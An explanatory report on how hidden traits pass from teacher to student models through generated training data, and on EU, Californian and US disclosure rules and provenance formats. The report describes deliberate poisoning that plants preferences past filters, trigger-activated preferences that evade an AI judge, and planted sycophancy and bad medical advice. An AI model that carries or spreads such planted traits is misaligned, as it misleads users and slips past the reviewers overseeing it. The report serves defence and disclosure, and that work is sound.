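The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this method, the student writes and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. NVIDIA used a closely related method, token-by-token grading, for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base. The preference passes partly because the teacher gives "bear" a slightly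 higher probability everywhere, and the student learns from those probabilities even if the word never appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation in a similar set-up, transfer dropped sharply.

### Ordinary prose crosses between families

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberate poisoning through short, normal-looking answers to everyday instructions, which give a teacher model much more room for expression than number lists do. The teachers, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, had a hidden prompt to favour a particular politician, country or religion, and filters removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. Student models from other companies still acquired the preference. After training on Gemma's answers, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan in 96 per cent of replies to questions about its favourite politician, and Catholicism in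 12 per cent of replies about its favourite religion. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 74 and 40 per cent, and those for the controls were zero.

Some researchers doubt that this is the same phenomenon. A commenter on *Subliminal learning across models*, an early blog account of such experiments, wanted to reserve the term "subliminal learning" for effects that don't cross between models, and guessed that this effect was "less spooky" because it is more predictable. The answers carry faint traces of meaning. When asked for a metaphor about homework, a teacher model with a Catholic leaning answered "A thorny crown". Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the Catholicism examples. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a newer AI judge, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often.

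The commenter's distinction seems right. Any competent student model can pick up a faint trace of meaning, so a different base model offers little protection. Knowing the teacher model's instructions and fine-tuning helps more, because a reviewer who knows about the Catholic prompt will notice the crown.

A form should ask for both the number of generated examples and their share of the training data, because experiments differ on which matters more. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered more than the count. They note that earlier work on poisoning found the reverse, and in the number experiments the count of distinct examples made a large difference. Clarke and colleagues, as described earlier, strengthened a bad dataset's effect by diluting it, and nobody can yet name a share below which a source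 is harmless.

### Choosing a generating model from another family

For a developer who trains on generated text, the easiest precaution is to generate it with a model whose base differs from that of the model being trained. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings, compared with a few per cent for the Llama student.

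To work out which facts about the generating model matter, the developer has to know its real base. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, is related to any student model built on Qwen, even though its name begins with "DeepSeek". The developers of many commercial models don't disclose the base.

Choosing a student that seems immune is a poor substitute. Nief and colleagues found no hidden transfer in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that Llama 3.1 8B students named their teacher's animal almost every time. The two teams used different amounts of data and different training settings, and a developer can't tell in advance which result to expect.

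### Mixing several teachers

A developer could also draw on several sources and hope that their quirks cancel out. Simply pooling the data doesn't achieve this, according to Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, who proposed a more careful method in *Defense via Consensus* (July 2026). They fine-tune a separate model on each source's data. These models then jointly write new answers to the original prompts, one token at a time, and a fresh student trains on the new answers. In the simplest version, the score of each possible next token *v* is the lowest probability that any of the models gives it:

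*s*(*v*) = min(*P*₁(*v*), *P*₂(*v*), …, *P*ₘ(*v*)).

Suppose one model gives "panda" a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.02. The method uses the lower probability as the score, so "panda" scores 0.02. A word with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.8. The method then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

In the test on hidden traits, two datasets both taught Qwen3-8B to end its replies with a joke. One also contained numbers from a panda-loving model, and the other contained numbers from an eagle-loving one. Narang and colleagues used a variant of the rule that falls back on the original model when the sources disagree. The final student ended 86 per cent of its replies with a joke, and its preferences for the two animals rose by only 0.55 percentage points in total. Pooling the datasets also preserved the joke ending, but it passed on more of the animal preferences.

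A second test used four source models that all taught a useful classification task, while one, two or three of them also taught bad medical advice. The students classified 86.4 to 87.5 per cent of requests correctly, up from 65.8 per cent before training, and gave bad advice in 2.5 to 5 per cent of medical answers. The protection weakened when only three of the four models had to agree. Bad answers rose from 1 in 80 with one bad source to 36 in 80 with three.

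The method works only if the developer knows which examples came from which source and the sources are distinct. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor posing as several could manufacture agreement. This could also happen by accident if two vendors generated their data with the same model. Their invoices would show two suppliers, and only a field naming the generating model would reveal the common source.

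### Testing for a known trait

Knowing the generating model also helps testers decide which traits to check for. *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, a forum post, describes experiments that begin with a trait the teacher already has. Its example is Google's Gemma 3 27B, which expresses negative emotion at a high rate. A developer who knew that their data came from that model could count expressions of distress in the student's replies, a test they would otherwise have little reason to run.

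Test results depend heavily on how the tester asks. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student trained under Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the tester used the same prompt. With no system prompt, the rate was 12.9 per cent, close to the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the real favourite in answers to everyday questions. They recommend asking both kinds of question.

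Testing works less well against a trait that someone has hidden on purpose. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly, an AI judge found something odd every time, compared with 30 per cent of the time for a clean model. The judge did much worse when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger phrase.

If nobody knows which trait to look for, the data may sometimes help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a tool that works backwards from a dataset to a prompt that could explain it. The researchers tested it on preference data, which is made up of pairs of answers with one marked as better. A model with a hidden instruction, for example to be sycophantic, had only chosen which pairs to keep, yet SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait. Such selection also affects students built on other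 models, so there is already reason to ask for the prompts of models that select data as well as those that write it. If tools like SALVE prove reliable, system prompts will become easier to check.

### The fields that the evidence supports

A teacher must have a trait before it can pass it to a student. In most of these experiments, the trait came from a system prompt or fine-tuning, so those two fields indicate what might be passed on. The base model and version indicate how easily it might be passed on.

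Testing the teacher can't replace asking how it was fine-tuned, because the strength of a teacher's preference may not predict how much of it students acquire. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears, using documents with either first-person or third-person statements. The first-person statements gave the teacher a stronger preference, but its students acquired less of it than students of the third-person teacher.

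| Field | What the answer helps to predict | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Whether the student is a close relative, which makes transfer through unrelated text much likelier | Strong for generated text; weak when the student trains on probabilities |
| Exact version | How readily the model passes traits on, and whether a flaw found later affects it | Moderate, from checkpoints of small models |
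| Fine-tuning of the generating model | Which traits it may carry | Strong that fine-tuning can plant a trait; weak on how much will pass |
| System prompt during generation or selection | Which traits the data may carry | Strong, though the prompts in experiments are unusually blunt |
| Share of data and number of distinct examples | How strong the effect might be | Mixed, with no known safe level |
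| Student's training method | Whether the student takes the trait up | Strong that it matters; no method is proven safe |

A company that sells a dataset can fill in the first four rows. The last two depend on what the buyer does with the data, so the student's developer has to supply them. Even a complete form would not predict the size of an effect. Nief and colleagues found that generating a fresh dataset from the same teacher changed the result much more than retraining the student did.

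### Back to the invented firm

The firm from the first section is fine-tuning model B on 100,000 examples, and the half generated by its own earlier version of B looks worst on almost every row. The teacher and student share a base model. The firm fine-tuned the teacher itself, perhaps on customer conversations that nobody has reviewed since, and probably ran it with a system prompt that gave it a persona. If the firm uses LoRA to save money, it is also using the method that transmits simple traits most strongly at this scale.

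The 20,000 examples from another open-weight family pose the least hidden risk, although they could still carry faint traces of meaning. The risk from the 30,000 commercial examples depends on whether the provider built its product on B, which the firm doesn't know. If the provider did, 80,000 of the 100,000 examples come from close relatives of the student.

The in-house data may be fine, since an earlier model with no harmful trait has none to pass on. But a firm with only a few days for checking should spend them on this data. It could list the earlier model's known faults and test the new model for each under the system prompt used in training, or have the other open-weight model rewrite some of the 50,000 answers. It can also complete the first four rows of the table for these examples from its own files, which it can't do for the commercial ones.

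## Reading what existing and proposed laws require

The firm could complete most of that table for its in-house examples, but neither of the two main laws on training data would make it publish all the answers. The EU's AI Act requires developers to name some of the models that generated their data, while California's AB 2013 requires them to disclose only whether they used synthetic data. Both laws predate the evidence on hidden traits. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and California enacted AB 2013 that September. The European Commission issued its disclosure form in July 2025, the same month Cloud and colleagues published the owl experiment.

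### The EU's public summary of training content

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model must tell the public, in a "sufficiently detailed summary", what went into its training. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do a wide range of tasks, and its provider is the company that places it on the EU market. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Open-source developers must also publish the summary, although the Act exempts them from some other duties.

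The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. A provider first identifies the model and gives the rough size of its training data. The provider then describes the data by type of source: public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

The summary is mainly for copyright owners. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act calls for it to be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that they and others can enforce their rights. The Commission discusses distillation as a competition issue, and expects companies to want to know whether someone has trained a new model on their models' outputs. It also hopes that researchers will use the summaries to study a model's risks, but its notice contains nothing about traits passing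 from one model to another. Most of the gaps in the form exist because it was designed for these purposes.

### What counts as synthetic data

Section 2.5 of the template covers data that the provider created, or had someone create, "for training the model directly on the outputs of another AI model". Its two examples are distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. This definition suits the purpose because it excludes road simulators and includes judges that score a student model's answers without writing any text. It would also include NVIDIA's token-by-token grading.

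The template excludes the use of AI models "to clean or enrich data", such as by writing text descriptions of images. That example is odd, because an image generator trained on those descriptions does learn from another model's words. The exclusion also leaves it unclear whether rewritten web pages are covered. When Niklaus and colleagues had SmolLM2 turn web pages into tutorials, the student models trained directly on SmolLM2's wording, which fits the definition. A developer could reply that it had only enriched the pages. The first reading is more convincing, because the template's examples of enrichment add labels to existing data, while a tutorial replaces the page it came from. The web code that NVIDIA cleaned with phi-4 would probably fall outside the definition.

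The same model-written text can belong in any of four parts of the form, depending as much on how the developer obtained it as on the definition.

| How the developer got the text | Part of the form | Does the developer name the generating model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a model, or hired someone to run one | Synthetic data | Yes, if the model is on the market |
| Downloaded a free public dataset | Public datasets | No, but it names and links to the dataset if it is large |
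| Bought an existing private dataset | Private datasets | No, and it names the dataset only if its use is public knowledge |
| Scraped the web | Scraped data | No, but it lists the domains that supplied the most content |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type, such as text, used to train the model. A reader who follows the link to a dataset like FinePhrase can learn which model generated it. For smaller datasets, a general description is enough, and the developer may mention that the content is synthetic.

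The third row shows a serious gap. Suppose a vendor has a model write 50,000 customer-service dialogues. A developer that commissioned them must name the model. A developer that bought them after they were written only has to describe them as synthetic text, even though the training data, and any trait hidden in it, is the same.

In the last row, a developer reports only what it can know, which is the dates of its crawl and the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content taken. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Under the template, a developer also cannot avoid reporting a model's outputs as synthetic data by posting them online and scraping them back, because it created that text for training.

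### When a developer must name the generating model

For synthetic data, the form has two boxes for the models that generated it. The first is for general-purpose models available on the market. The developer must name each one it used and link to that model's public summary if there is one.

The second box is for all other models, including the developer's own unreleased ones. The developer must provide "information" about the model, but the template doesn't require its name. The information includes a general description of the model's training data, if the developer knows it and people need it to exercise their rights, or if leaving it out would let the developer avoid other parts of the template. The Commission seems to have wanted to prevent a kind of laundering, in which a developer could train a private model on pirated novels, have it write stories, train a public model on those stories,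 and report only the stories.

This division is nearly backwards for hidden traits. A developer must name a distantly related model from another company but may describe its own unreleased models in general terms, even though those are often the new model's closest relatives.

Naming the generating model can still leave out important information. For the owl experiment, a summary would name GPT-4.1 nano but omit the teacher's prompt. A summary may also omit the generating model's version. The template requires the provider to identify its own model by version, as in "Llama 3.1-405B", but requires only "the name" of a generating model. A developer could arguably write "Qwen3", which covers a whole family of models.

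The links between summaries are the best feature of the design. Each summary must name any marketed model that the provider modified to make the new one. A reader could therefore start with a student model, follow a link to the summary of the model that generated its training data, and learn which base model that model came from.

The chain of summaries will often have gaps, because someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider, and has to publish a summary, only if the modification is large enough. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set the indicative threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B almost certainly falls below that threshold, because DeepSeek only fine-tuned an existing Qwen model to make it. A summary of Nemotron 3 Ultra would have to name the DeepSeek model as a generating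 model, but there may never be a summary of that model to link to. In this case, the DeepSeek model's name happens to identify its Qwen base.

The form also requires little detail about quantities. A provider reports the size of its text data in one of three ranges (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion) and need not break the total down by source. NVIDIA would select the top range for Nemotron 3 Ultra whether the synthetic share was 46 per cent or 1 per cent.

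### Dates, fines and powers in the EU

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and a provider must publish the summary by the day it places a new model on the EU market. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission. They may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, if they explain each gap. A provider that keeps training a released model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would materially change its contents.

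The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and demand corrections. It can also use the Act's wider powers to request documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million.

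The Commission has reserved the right to revise the template as it gains experience. It could add "version" to the box for generating models without new legislation. Requiring system prompts and exact proportions would be harder to justify under the Act, which provides only for a summary. The Commission has already declined to require disclosure of the mix of sources because of trade secrets.

### California's AB 2013

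Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required a developer to post documentation about its training data before making a generative AI system available to the public in California, whether or not users pay. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. The requirement applies again after each substantial modification, and Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that the law therefore covers companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

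The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items for the documentation:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
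7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation

The last item requires only a yes or a no. A developer "may" add why it needed synthetic data, but doesn't have to name the model that generated it. The term "sources" in the first item probably doesn't include the generating model either, because the legislature dealt with synthetic data separately and made even explaining its purpose optional.

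The definition of synthetic data generation is a bigger problem. California's *Civil Code section 3110* defines it as using "seed data" to create artificial data that share some of the seed's statistical characteristics. This suits a hospital that turns real patient records into invented ones with the same spread of ages and illnesses, but it fits distillation poorly. A developer who asks a model to solve 10,000 mathematics problems starts with the problems, and the solutions don't statistically resemble them. A judge model that scores a student model's answers may create no artificial data of this kind. A developer who reads the definition literally could train a model entirely on a rival model's answers and claim that "no" is a truthful answer to item 12. A court might well reject that reading, but the EU's phrase "outputs of another AI model" avoids the dispute.

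Item 9 of California's law requires a developer to disclose that it cleaned or modified its data, a disclosure that the EU's synthetic data section leaves out. This would cover NVIDIA's use of phi-4 on web code, though NVIDIA would not have to mention phi-4.

The required level of detail is uncertain. The documentation must include a "high-level summary", and the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that legislators replaced a stricter "description of each dataset" with those words. The firm doubts that a single collective summary satisfies the Act's purpose, since a bare list of sources wouldn't show who supplied which dataset. Crowell & Moring similarly asks in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* whether it would be enough to write that a model was "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images".

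The three exemptions cover systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is flying aircraft in US airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal entity. Small companies and open-weight developers get no general exemption, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no enforcer. The state would likely enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute that lets the state sue over unlawful business practices. Popular AI reports that a state Assembly committee identified this route while considering the bill, and that California's Justice Department later requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosures.

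### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the law. The company makes three constitutional arguments, and all of them would matter to a stronger rule on generating models.

xAI's main argument is that the law compels it to speak. The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the toughest test, which few laws survive. California would have to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is closely fitted to that interest.

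xAI also treats its data sources as trade secrets. A trade secret is property, and the Constitution forbids the government to take property without paying for it. xAI argues that forced publication would destroy the secret and so amount to a taking. California points out that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In its September 2026 reply, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

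Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague for a developer to know what it must disclose. The words "high-level summary" and the open-ended list give this argument some force.

California responds to the speech argument by saying that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like those on a label, and that courts apply a less demanding test to such statements. It also argues that the information helps people compare AI systems and work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from.

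On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. On the early record, Bernal considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a state must show that a rule directly advances a substantial interest without going much further than necessary. Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and later paused the district court case so that xAI could appeal.

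The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, leaving the constitutional questions open.

A law that required developers to name their generating models would be less vague than AB 2013, because a list of model names and versions is much more definite than a high-level summary. It would also be more clearly linked to the interest that California claims, because testers tracing a bias could start with the named model, whereas users can learn almost nothing about where a bias came from if a developer only answers "yes" to using synthetic data.

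The trade-secret argument would be harder to answer. A full list of generating models and their tasks is part of the recipe for a product. NVIDIA published its recipe, but a company that sells access to a closed model has more to lose. The EU template weakens the argument only for the models' names, because a name that a developer has already published in the EU is no longer a secret in California.

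### Proposals in Washington

Congress has not passed an equivalent law, although members of both chambers have introduced bills. The Senate bill is the AI Systems Transparency Act, according to the Targeted News Service. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, lists its sponsors as Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Walter's *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (2026) identifies user data, safeguards and risks as the main subjects of public disclosure. These do not include the models used to generate training data, and a developer could describe all three subjects without naming any such model.

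The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, which Representative Don Beyer introduced in the U.S. House, comes closer to requiring developers to disclose which models generated their training data. It would direct the FTC to write rules on publishing information about training data and algorithms. FedScoop reports that the sponsors want detailed summaries of training data sources. Whether those summaries had to name the models that generated the data would depend largely on how the FTC defined a source.

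The same bill would make the base model easier to find. Anyone who built on a covered model would have to link to the original model's disclosures and report significant changes or retraining, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The firm adds that the bill creates no new penalties and relies on the FTC's existing powers. Unlike the EU rule, the bill would exempt "fully open-source" models. This would leave large gaps in lineage records, because developers generate so much of their synthetic data with models whose weights anyone can download. The gaps would be smaller if the FTC defined "fully open-source" to include only models with published training data.

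Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes disclosure to the government instead of the public. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that the group's framework would let the federal government see more of AI's role in developing new models. The framework, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), proposes that developers file confidential reports every quarter, and after any material change, on how far AI has automated their research and development. Accredited private verifiers would check compliance under government supervision.

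Writing training data is one of the jobs AI now does in a laboratory, so such a report might well mention a model that generated the data. But the report's aim is to alert the government to fast progress. Unless the filing rules required a list of the models, a company could report only that AI wrote half of its training data. Confidential filing would at least answer much of xAI's objection about rivals.

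The most direct proposal is in *Beijing's AI Playbook* (November 2026), in which two House committee chairmen recommended a model provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models and datasets that went into a system. The list would not automatically include a model that generated training data, because such a model contributes only text, whereas a base model becomes part of the finished product. The standard would need to cover generating models expressly, or developers could omit them from a list that still looked complete.

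Another bill could override California's rule, AB 2013, before any of these proposals became law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If Congress passed a version that overrode AB 2013 without replacing its disclosure requirement, US developers would no longer have to disclose even that they used synthetic data.

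### China's duty to explain data to regulators

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, also rely on disclosure to the government. Under Article 19, a provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data when regulators inspect it, but it need not publish the explanation. The article doesn't mention models that generate training data, though an inspector could reasonably treat one as a source. This requirement is closer to the American group's idea than to the EU summary, except that the provider answers when asked instead of filing every quarter.

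### What the invented firm would have to publish

The firm that is fine-tuning model B would probably publish nothing under the EU rule. Suppose that B's developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, that each of the firm's 100,000 examples is 1,000 tokens long, and that the firm goes through them three times. The firm then trains on

100,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 300 million tokens,

which is 0.003 per cent of B's 10 trillion. For a model of the same size, computing power rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the firm is nowhere near the guide figure of one third. It does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model. B's developer must publish a summary of B, but that summary won't cover what the firm did afterwards.

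California's law has no such threshold. If the firm's chatbot is open to the public in California and the fine-tuning materially changes how it performs, the firm must post documentation. It could satisfy item 12 with one sentence: "We used synthetic data generation in developing this service." It would also have to describe the sources of its datasets at a high level, but "AI-generated customer-service dialogues" might be enough.

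The table shows how much more the EU form would reveal if the firm's project were large enough for the rule to apply. It assumes that the firm never put its earlier version of B on the market.

| Fact | EU template | California |
|---|---|---|
| The firm used model-generated data | Published | Published |
| The new model is built on B | Published, with B's version | Not required |
| 50,000 examples came from the firm's earlier version of B | General information about that model, with no name required | Not required |
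| 30,000 came from a commercial model | Name of the model | Not required |
| 20,000 came from another open-weight model | Name of the model | Not required |
| How many examples came from each model | Not required | Not required |
| System prompts used to generate the examples | Not required | Not required |

Under the EU form, the firm might also have to disclose something about how it trained its earlier model. If it had fine-tuned that model on customer conversations, it might need to mention them so that the customers could exercise their data protection rights. This disclosure would be required to protect privacy, but it would also help a reader worried about hidden traits.

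The EU form would reveal least about the in-house examples, which are the riskiest half of the data. The commercial examples would be the most awkward for the firm to disclose, because it would have to name a model it had used in breach of the provider's terms. The firm could avoid naming the model by instead buying a private dataset that a vendor had generated with the same model.

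## Writing a record of which model produced the data

The firm can disclose only what it wrote down. If nobody saved the system prompt when the model ran, the firm will have to guess when a regulator asks for it two years later. Several standard formats for describing datasets and models already exist, although their designers mostly had licences, privacy or software security in mind. To support provenance disclosure, a format needs fields for the generating model's name, its exact version, the prompt it ran under, and the model's lineage.

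### Datasheets and other documents for people to read

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the datasheets that come with electronic components. The dataset's creator writes prose answers to a few dozen questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it.

Some of the questions touch on generated data. One is about whether the creator observed the data directly, got it from people's own reports, or inferred it from other data, and its examples include model-based guesses of someone's age or language. Another covers the means of collection, such as sensors, human curation, software programs and APIs (connections through which one program uses another). The answers have room for all four facts, but an author in a hurry could write only "collected through a software API".

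Data cards, which Google researchers proposed in 2022, contain much the same information in a more compact layout. On Hugging Face, where developers share many of their open models and datasets, a data card is the page that introduces a dataset. These pages cover a vast number of datasets, but *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) describes the documentation as uneven and often incorrect, because it comes from a loosely organized group of contributors.

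The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wrote its Data Provenance Standards for businesses that buy and share data. Nineteen corporations, including IBM, Nike and Walmart, worked on them. The standards are short and structured, and they include a way to trace one dataset back to another. A buyer can use them to learn how the supplier obtained the data, but they have no dedicated field for the model that generated the data or its prompt.

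### The case for a common standard

Longpre and several co-authors also work on the Data Provenance Initiative, in which AI and legal experts trace the sources and licences of popular text datasets. They are most worried about collections assembled from hundreds of smaller datasets, because the original records tend to disappear when someone merges the files. Each existing tool deals with part of the problem, and records made with one tool often don't work with another.

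They propose unifying the existing standards instead of writing another one. Software should be able to combine the records of two datasets and work out the properties of the mixture, such as which licence terms apply. It should also be able to trace a dataset's ancestors back to their sources. The fields they recommend include "Source Lineage" and "Generation Methods". The second covers the people, organisations and models that created the data, so a generating model would clearly belong there, though the list has no separate entries for its version or prompt.

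Longpre and colleagues point out that wide coverage, detail and accuracy are hard to achieve at once. The Initiative's records are detailed and accurate, but experts have to compile them by hand, which limits how many datasets they can cover. Longpre and colleagues also warn that an onerous standard could impose costs that small developers can't afford and so favour large companies.

Both problems are milder for data that a developer generates on purpose. The script that calls the model already contains the model's name, the prompt and the settings, so it can save them with each answer. This takes less work than reconstructing the record afterwards.

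### Croissant

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, published by the AI engineering consortium MLCommons. A Croissant file accompanies a dataset and tells software what the files contain and how to load them. Version 1.1, from January 2026, recommends an existing web vocabulary called PROV-O for provenance. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) uses three of its properties:

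- `prov:wasDerivedFrom` points to the dataset that this one came from.
- `prov:wasGeneratedBy` describes the activity that produced the data, such as a web crawl, and can include the date.
- `prov:wasAttributedTo` identifies the person, organisation or program responsible.

A developer can attach these to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One example in the specification attributes a column of labels to "SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2", so a developer could already record a language model and its version the same way. PROV-O also has a `prov:used` property, which links an activity to its inputs and could hold the prompt.

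Provenance is optional in a Croissant file, which needs only a name, a description, a licence, a creator and a few other basics to be valid. The Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face alone, but this figure doesn't show how many of the files name a generating model. A hosting site can create the metadata automatically from a data card, and if the card omits the model, the Croissant file will too.

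### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that when someone finds a flaw in a shared library, companies can check which of their products contain it. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, are two established formats.

SPDX stores facts as relationships between two things. Three of the relationships in version 3.0.1, `generates`, `trainedOn` and `descendantOf`, are enough to connect a student model to its dataset, the dataset to the model that generated it, and that model to its base model. A developer can also record the generation run as a "build", a term that normally means turning source code into a working program. The prompts are the build's inputs (`hasInput`), the generating model is its tool (`usesTool`) and the dataset is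 its output (`hasOutput`).

A record can meet the standard without any of this. The conformance rules in SPDX's *Dataset* profile require only that each dataset have one declared licence and one concluded licence. The next version may make provenance easier to record. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) lists provenance among the planned improvements and counts 76 relationship types, up from 59. But SPDX (2026) released the January candidate for testing only and warned that features could still change.

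CycloneDX handles base models well. In version 1.7, `pedigree.ancestors` lists the models that a model derives from, and `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets` points to its training data. CycloneDX's published example is a speech model built on "base-phoneme-model", version 0.9.0, and trained on "Speech Training Data". The dataset's entry includes a publisher, a web address and the classification "public", but does not identify who or what was speaking, so a reader could not tell if another speech model had produced the recordings.

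A developer could list the generating model as an ancestor of the dataset or name it in a custom property. Listing it as an ancestor of the model trained on that dataset would be a mistake, because readers would think it was the base model.

CycloneDX is stricter than most about versions. Its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* identifies a model by its address and a commit hash, a code for one exact state of an online repository. The guide's example begins `pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@ef3c5c9`. The guide also includes prompt templates, but these are for training or running the model being documented. Instructions given to another model that generated its training data would need a separate entry.

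In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary list of minimum contents for such bills of materials. The list includes lineage in a model's description and expressly mentions "models used for distillation or finetuning" (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). A bill of materials that followed it would therefore cover at least some generating models. The two House committee chairmen's recommendation left unclear whether such models would be covered. But the G7 wording groups teacher models and base models together as predecessors, so a record could name both without distinguishing them. *AIBOM Fields Explained*, by the software company Redwerk, counts ten further elements for datasets, including provenance and dependency relationships.

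The table compares the places each format offers for the four facts.

| Format | Generating model | Version | Prompt used to generate the data | Generating model's lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or data card | In prose | In prose | In prose | In prose |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | No dedicated field | No | No | No, only the dataset's |
| Croissant 1.1 | `prov:wasAttributedTo` | Part of the model's label | Possible with `prov:used` | Possible with `prov:wasDerivedFrom` |
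| SPDX 3.0.1 | `generates` | `packageVersion` | `hasInput` on a build | `descendantOf` and `trainedOn` |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Dataset's pedigree or a custom property | `version` and `purl` | Custom property | `pedigree.ancestors` |
| G7 minimum elements | Model description | Model version | No dedicated element | Model description |

SPDX fits best, and Croissant is a reasonable choice for a company that only publishes datasets. But if a rule required only "an SPDX file", many valid files would not name any generating model, so the rule would have to list the required fields.

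### Signed statements inside files

All these records are stored alongside a dataset, where they can go missing. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a partnership of Adobe, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, has a specification that instead puts a signed statement of origin, called a manifest, into the media file itself.

Suppose a company's image generator makes a picture of a bridge. The software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file's contents. It then writes statements recording that an AI model created the picture, which program it was, and the hash. The specification also allows the software to list what went into the picture, including the text prompt. The company then signs the statements with a secret key linked to a certificate in its name. Anyone who receives the picture can recalculate the hash and check the signature,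 and the check fails if someone has altered the picture or the statements.

A valid signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has changed them since. The company could still have signed something false.

Image files have room for a manifest alongside the picture, but plain text does not, so a person who copies a paragraph out of a chatbot gets only the characters. Recent versions of the specification allow a manifest to be embedded in text as invisible characters, but ordinary text cleaning deletes those. Labeling training data this way would also be awkward, because a dataset of 100,000 short answers would need 100,000 manifests, many of them longer than the answers.

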